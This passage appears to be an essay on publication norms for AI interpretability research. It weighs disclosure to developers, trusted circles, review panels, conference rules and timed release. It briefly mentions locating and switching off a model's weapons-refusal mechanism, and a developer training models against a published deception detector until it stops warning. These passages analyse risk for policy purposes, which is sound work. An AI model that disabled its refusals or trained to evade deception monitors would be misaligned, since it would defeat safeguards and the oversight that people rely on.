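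The German physicists of 1940 could have used the correct carbon measurement, but they got it wrong when they tried to make it themselves. The measurement would have been little use for defence, since knowing how to build a reactor doesn't help anyone survive a bomb. The benefits and risks of publishing encryption research are more balanced because the same method protects both a bank and a foreign army, which may be why Inman and Hellman could each be partly right.

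Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. People who misuse AI often exploit ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice.

They also reject the argument that publishing does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This seems to conflict with the earlier model of rediscovery, in which the harm from publishing depends on how soon others would find the result. But someone writing a rule for the field should ignore the argument, because if Joliot and the Columbia group each publish only because they expect the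 other to, both would do better under a shared rule. The rediscovery model suits a researcher who is deciding alone and has good evidence that the others won't follow any rule, since staying silent would gain only a short delay.

### Does interpretability have a vendor?

Some interpretability results resemble software flaws. Suppose a researcher discovers which part of a model's internal activity makes it refuse to help with weapons, and how to switch it off. The model's developer is then the obvious vendor to tell. If customers reach the model through the developer's own service, the developer can retrain it or add a filter for everyone at once, so a short delay before publication would make sense. If the developer has released the model openly, people can keep using old copies that the developer can't patch, and the case is closer to the master keys. When many models share the same weakness,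 the researcher has many vendors to tell, and some of them may be careless or hostile.

The junior employee's finding is different because the harm would come from developers who used it to build more powerful models than they could control. It doesn't reveal a fault that a patch could fix. Shevlane and Dafoe mostly discuss deliberate attackers, but they suggest that their framework could also apply to people who use a technology carelessly. The concern would then be other AI companies, many of which could apply her finding. Some would soon discover it themselves, so publication would mainly help the rest.

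Which parts of a result are worth withholding also depends on who might misuse it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that code is especially useful to less skilled people, because a capable team can often rebuild it from the paper, while a strong scientific insight helps teams that are nearly good enough to have found it themselves. If the danger is that leading developers will make their models stronger, a researcher could withhold her code and still give them most of what they need by publishing the paper. Withholding the code would mostly inconvenience students and small safety groups.

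A detector for deceptive behaviour raises a further difficulty, because knowledge that helps with defence can also help someone evade that defence. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a team that built Grover, a model that generates fake news, and a system to detect its output. After the team filtered out the articles the system caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the system could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. A developer who trained a model against a published deception detector could run into the same problem.

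A researcher who followed the software custom would therefore give the detector to AI developers in confidence before publishing it. But a software vendor normally has a good reason to fix a flaw reported to it, whereas an AI developer can use the detector either to test its models or to train them until the detector stops giving warnings. In the second case, the researcher has given the detector to a developer she was worried about.

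## Institutions that could share the judgement

The junior employee, her company and outside safety researchers each know something that the others need in order to judge her result. An institution could use what all three know without leaving the decision to any one of them. It could take at least five forms: a required second opinion, a trusted circle across several organisations, a review panel with a stated voting rule, conditions set by conferences and funders, or a fixed period of secrecy followed by release. Each needs rules about what authors submit, who judges it, how many judges must agree, whom the decision binds and how to appeal.

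### A required second opinion

Hobbhahn and Chan advised authors who are unsure to ask someone more senior. The simplest institution would be a rule requiring authors to consult someone. Before posting anything, even a preprint, an author would send a draft and a short statement of its likely uses to one person outside her team, who would reply in writing within a week. The author would still decide, so she would have nothing to appeal, but she would have to keep the reply and show it if the release went badly.

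The statement could follow a questionnaire proposed in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed how other fields handle hazardous information. Staff at AI companies would answer it before any major release. They would imagine that the release had led to a catastrophe and explain how. If they could give even a somewhat plausible explanation, they should consider releasing the work differently. They would also say whether the same result would make it easier for their own company to build AGI if another group published it. This is a good question for engineers, because they know much more about how they would use a competitor's result than about how a competitor would use theirs.

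Checklists seem to have reduced fatal complications in medicine, but medical checklists often consist of definite steps, and Wasil and colleagues accept that risks from AI are less straightforward. Authors may treat the questions on an AI research checklist as a formality or use their answers to justify a decision they have already made.

An author who can choose her adviser can keep asking advisers until one agrees. At the earlier error rate of 16%, if she asked three independent advisers about a harmful paper, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would approve it. Requiring her to keep every reply would make this harder to hide.

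The rule would be hardest on newcomers who don't know anyone senior. Someone would have to publish a list of willing advisers, and probably pay them if many authors used it.

### A trusted circle across organisations

Soares wanted his closed community to span several organisations, with members promising not to use shared results to advance capabilities. He acknowledged that secrecy would slow research and that closing the field would hinder its growth, which he thought was important.

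He didn't say how the network would operate, but other forum users suggested some details. One proposed central whitelists of trusted people and organisations, standard security levels for messages, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. Another imagined a private version of arXiv where authors would choose their readers, who might sign a legal promise not to use the work for capabilities without permission. The second user couldn't picture the scheme working but thought it might contain parts of an answer.

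In such a circle, members would submit results by posting them to the others, and nobody would judge each result individually. Members would instead judge whom to admit, perhaps by a two-thirds vote, and the promise would bind everyone they admitted. The circle would also need a way to release results. For example, a member could give a month's notice that she wanted to publish her own work, and anyone who objected could take the dispute to an agreed outsider.

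Computer security teams already label messages in a similar way, using the Traffic Light Protocol. As Wasil and colleagues describe it, recipients may not share red messages at all, and may share amber ones only with people who need to know. They can share green messages with closely trusted people and white ones with anyone.

Biologists have also shared hazardous information selectively without a standing network. When one team discovered a bacterial strain that produced a new and highly lethal nerve toxin, it left the genetic sequence out of its first paper but gave it to colleagues so they could quickly develop an antitoxin. Members of an interpretability circle would often receive a result only because it might interest them, which is a weaker reason to risk sharing it than the need for an antitoxin.

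The promise could be legally binding or, as Lucius suggested, be based on honour. An honour-based agreement is quick to set up, but the worst penalty for breaking it is expulsion. A member who breaks a contract may have to pay damages, but a large company's lawyers could take months to approve the contract, and a small research group may be unable to afford a lawsuit.

Larger circles are also more likely to leak, which is why Conjecture kept secrets even from its own staff. But smaller circles exclude more people who could help. Newcomers find it particularly hard to get in, because members will want to see good work before admitting them, and much of what they would need to read to produce it is inside the circle. One forum user suggested invitation-only workshops as a less harmful way to recruit than publicity. Members could meet newcomers there, but somebody would still have to know whom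 to invite.

### A review panel with a voting rule

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies and universities, worked on publication norms a few years before Wasil and colleagues did. Its white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), made six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

As part of the same work, Partnership on AI suggested a pool of experts who could advise on difficult cases. A coordinator would choose a suitable group for each paper, and the experts would sign strict confidentiality agreements so that companies needn't fear leaks to competitors. The pool might include security specialists, social scientists, representatives of affected communities and science-fiction writers, who are used to imagining how technology could go wrong. Authors who followed the advice might receive a certificate.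 In 2019 Partnership on AI had held a small dinner at which the guests played a review panel and discussed whether to publish an imaginary paper with its code, data and model.

Wasil and colleagues wanted each company to start with its own review board, which an outside organisation might later replace. In their example, five volunteers from the company's safety teams read the abstract, skim the paper and approve it if it is clearly harmless. Otherwise they study it and advise the company's leaders to publish it, withhold it or publish only part of it. A board might have two weeks for this. OpenAI had listed only 18 publications for 2022, and Wasil and colleagues expected a board to review three to ten decisions in full at the publishing rates of the time.

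Neither the expert pool nor the company board was proposed with a voting rule, and Wasil and colleagues left each company to decide whether its board's decisions would be binding. For a panel to have real authority, its members need to know in advance how many votes are needed to release a paper. Given the earlier estimates of how often people misjudge papers, three votes out of five would be a sensible threshold unless much more was at stake with harmful papers than with good ones. The rules should also cover missed deadlines. If a paper is released automatically when the deadline passes, the panel can't block it by ignoring it. An author who lost could appeal once, with new evidence, to different members of the pool. The decision would bind only authors whose employers or funders had signed up.

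The people a panel is supposed to check can also influence it. Wasil and colleagues worried that a company's staff might approve a paper because they feared retaliation from leaders who wanted it published. They also wanted the board to consider corporate interests alongside catastrophic risks. That would make it hard for outsiders to tell why a paper never appeared. Partnership on AI warned that a company might adopt an overly restrictive policy to protect its intellectual property and call this responsible publication. The researchers who complained about Google DeepMind's internal approvals described a similar problem.

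Outside members would help, especially if the panel recorded its votes and published its reasons once a paper was out. But the best judges of a result's commercial value often work for companies that could profit from it, and each outside member adds to the risk of a leak. Having only a few people from the pool review each paper would reduce that risk.

Outside evaluators who test a company's models, and auditors who inspect its safety controls, don't automatically get a say over the company's research papers. They would have one only if their agreement with the company granted it.

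### Conditions set by conferences and funders

Conferences already review every paper they accept, so they can ask about possible harm without setting up a new body. In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to follow a code of ethics and complete a checklist. Under the code, authors should consider whether people could use their work to injure, kill, discriminate or deceive, among other harms. The conference doesn't accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors who reveal a security flaw should follow the system owner's responsible-disclosure procedure.

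If reviewers suspect a breach of the code, they can refer the paper to ethics reviewers, who write comments. The authors can respond, and the ordinary reviewers take the comments into account. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the programme chairs can do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says such rejections are rare and that in past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. It asks each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers.

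ICML, another leading machine learning conference, requires less of authors. Under its *Research Ethics*, they should make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss risks directly associated with their methods. They needn't deal comprehensively with the risk that someone will apply a general-purpose method in an unforeseeable or speculative way. Soares is worried about something very close to that risk, so an author could follow the rules and still write little or nothing about capabilities. Reviewers can flag a paper under six headings, including privacy, bias and harmful applications, but none covers making AI systems more powerful.

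Conferences on language processing rely heavily on disclosure. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for several of them, expects authors to discuss the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. Authors also complete a checklist on responsible research, and a misleading answer can lead to rejection without a full review. Since 2025, accepted papers have included the completed checklist as an appendix (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025).

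Questions for authors are the part of the earlier proposals that conferences most clearly use in 2026. Conferences can't have taken the idea from Wasil and colleagues, who cited the 2021 NeurIPS checklist as one of their own models. The NeurIPS and ICML rules don't require authors to consult anyone before posting a preprint, which is when a result usually becomes public.

NeurIPS allows authors to post a preprint while their paper is under review. If the conference rejects the paper, they have two weeks to opt to make it public on OpenReview, the website that handles the reviews. A rejection therefore denies them a prestigious publication but doesn't stop them from releasing the result. Authors can respond to the ethics reviewers before the decision, and those who don't need the conference can ignore it.

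Some conference rules also push authors towards openness. ICML considers reproducibility and whether code is available when choosing papers, and NeurIPS expects authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. Partnership on AI warned that a conference might reject a team's paper because the team had responsibly withheld data. A conference could avoid this by letting a few reviewers inspect the withheld material in confidence.

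Funders can set conditions before the research starts. In 2021, according to Wasil and colleagues, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence began requiring approval from an ethics board before the projects it funded could start. A funder of interpretability research could similarly ask applicants for a plan for handling a hazardous result, have outside experts judge the plan, and make following it a condition of the grant. Applicants who disagreed could revise the plan or look for money elsewhere.

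A grant can also make it harder to withhold risky results. Partnership on AI imagined a team whose funding depends on publishing everything, and which realises halfway through a project that some of its results are risky. The funder could prevent this problem by letting the team hold back results when an independent reviewer agrees. But as with pathogen research, grant conditions would have little effect on a company that pays for its own work.

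### Withholding for a fixed term

Authors can also decide in advance when secrecy will end. Partnership on AI uses the term "timed release" for setting and announcing a date, and "evented release" for waiting until something happens, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. Wasil and colleagues' third proposal combines the two. Authors would write up a potentially dangerous finding, record the date, and store the paper in an encrypted private repository with a short explanation of why they had withheld it. They would publish both documents if another team published something similar enough. If nobody did so within a set time, they could choose to publish anyway.

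Under that rule, a paper would stay secret if its author did nothing. A stricter rule would release it automatically at the end of the term, so that anyone who wanted more secrecy had to justify it. For example, the term could be 12 months, and the authors or their company could ask for six more if a majority of an outside panel agreed to each extension. An author who wanted to publish early, perhaps because safety researchers needed the result, could appeal to the same panel. The rule would bind everyone who had put a paper in the repository.

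The recorded date is meant to protect the authors' claim to have been first. In the 17th century, Robert Hooke protected his claim to the law of springs by publishing it as an anagram, which he could later unscramble to show that he had already known it. An author today can publish a short code computed from the text of her paper. Nobody can reconstruct the paper from the code, but once she releases the paper, readers can check that the two match.

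A researcher who kept a result secret may not get her paper accepted later, even if she can prove she was first. NeurIPS generally treats papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous, so it won't reject a submission because of them. That rule wouldn't protect her if she had kept her result secret since the previous spring and another group had posted the same one in September 2025. Conferences could fix this by accepting the date on which she deposited the paper. Even then, she would probably share the citations with the other group, as Wasil and colleagues concede.

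Somebody also has to decide when another paper is "sufficiently similar", and an author impatient for credit may decide that very early. A more serious problem is that only another publication can end the secrecy early. If the other groups are companies that use the result without publishing it, the paper stays secret for the full 12 months even though the people its authors worried about already have the result.

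Nobody can use the delay to write a patch, as a software company would. Unless safety researchers can read the paper during the delay and act on it, waiting may not reduce the danger much.

### One result through all five designs

Suppose the junior employee and her three co-authors finish a new training method on 1 April 2026. The method makes a model's internal features readable and halves the cost of running the model. The company has agreed to follow whichever of the five designs is in force.

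*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* discusses a similar possibility, a breakthrough in understanding superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which makes each one hard to pick out. Hobbhahn and Chan thought this breakthrough might make transformers both more efficient and easier to understand. They argued that this could be better than gaining efficiency through scale and trial and error. But they expected engineers to quickly modify the new designs in ways that made them less interpretable again.

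The decision about the junior employee's method therefore depends largely on whether engineers could keep the saving and discard the readability. Suppose publication would do 6 units of harm if they could and 4 units of good if they couldn't, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. Publishing at once is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 on average, while withholding is worth 0. Testing first, and publishing only if the saving and the readability can't be separated, is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, minus the value lost to the effort and delay of testing. This assumes the test is reliable, but one team's failure to separate them might not mean that others would fail too.

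The table shows what would probably happen to this method and to a routine finding that the team completes on the same day, assuming the authors want to publish both.

| Design | Who decides on the new method | When the public can read about it | When the public can read the routine finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | The authors, after one person's advice | About 8 April | About 8 April |
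| Trusted circle | The authors, unless a member objects | 1 May at the earliest | 1 May |
| Review panel | Five reviewers, by majority vote | Late May, or never | Mid-April at the latest |
| Conference conditions | The authors | 1 April, as a preprint | 1 April, as a preprint |
| Fixed term | Nobody, unless someone asks for an exception | 1 April 2027, or sooner if another group publishes | 1 April, if exempt |

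A second opinion relies on a single adviser thinking to ask for the test, and the authors can ignore the advice. An interpretability researcher may be so pleased to have readable features that she treats the saving as a bonus. An engineer would be more likely to see the saving's importance, but may know less about what safety researchers could do with the method.

In the trusted circle, safety teams at other companies could start using the method within days, and one of them might run the test. But it would be unclear what the promise not to advance capabilities required, because a company that adopted the method to make its model readable could also run twice as many copies for the same money. Forbidding members to adopt it would waste most of the safety benefit, while allowing them to would give them an advantage over everyone outside, and some people would want to join for that reason.

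The review panel would be the most likely to insist on the test, because its members would read the paper closely and could make release conditional on the result. The company could run the test in May, and the panel could vote at the end of the month. But the panel would first have to recognise that the paper needs a full review. If the abstract describes only readable features, whoever screens it may let it through without one. If the test separates the saving from the readability, the company will also have a method for making cheaper models with no safety benefit. Under these rules, the panel could stop the company from publishing that method but not from using it.

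NeurIPS rules allowed the authors to post a preprint on the day they finished, more than three months before the conference's main ethics review period began on 6 July. A reviewer also seems unlikely to refer the paper to ethics reviewers, since a model that is cheaper and easier to understand doesn't obviously breach the code. The paper might even look good under the code's heading on the environment, because a model that costs half as much to run probably uses less electricity.

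A fixed term avoids a hasty release without requiring anyone to agree about the danger. But safety researchers might spend a year studying models that are harder to read than they need to be, while the company saves half its running costs. The paper would come out on 1 April 2027 whether or not anyone had run the test. If the saving turned out to be easy to separate, the delay would only have postponed the harm.

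### The cost to ordinary work

The routine finding, an induction head in a newly released open model, is one more example of a known mechanism, so almost any delay to this paper is a waste.

A second opinion would take the authors a week and an adviser perhaps an hour. The trusted circle would hold the paper back for a month unless members could mark harmless work as public at once. A student outside the circle would lose the most from the wait, because another worked example might be more useful to a student than to an expert. Conference rules would add only a checklist, which takes little time but probably wouldn't reveal anything new about this paper.

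The reviewing time a panel needs depends mostly on how it screens papers. Suppose it receives 200 interpretability papers a year, two of which are hazardous. If five reviewers each spent eight hours on every paper, they would need 8,000 hours a year, about as much as four people working full time. Now suppose one person spends 15 minutes on each abstract and sends 12 papers on for full review. Screening would take 50 hours and the full reviews 480, for a total of 530 hours.

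Screening makes the panel practical, but it also introduces mistakes. If the screener flags 90% of hazardous papers and 5% of harmless ones, about 12 papers a year will get a full review, roughly ten of them harmless. There is a 19% chance that at least one of the two hazardous papers will not get a full review.

Partnership on AI recommended a quick route for low-risk work, partly because researchers may avoid a review process that is too cumbersome. It also worried that small organisations couldn't afford a thorough review, and that talented young researchers might choose employers with no review because publishing freely is better for their careers. If that happened often, the most careful organisations would lose some of the people they needed.

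A fixed term would be the worst design for routine work if it applied to every paper, since a paper about one open model may interest few people a year later. Wasil and colleagues intended their repository for findings that contribute most to competition between companies or to the spread of dangerous capabilities, so such a paper would be exempt. But someone would then have to judge each paper at the start, and a fixed term was supposed to make that judgement less important.

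Combining the designs would avoid many of these problems. An adviser could read every paper and send only the doubtful ones to a panel, and a fixed term could apply only to papers the panel withheld. The induction-head paper would appear after about a week. The new training method would reach the panel if the adviser noticed the saving. If the panel voted to withhold it, it would come out a year later unless the panel extended the term. A university group outside this arrangement could still publish the same method on the day it found it.
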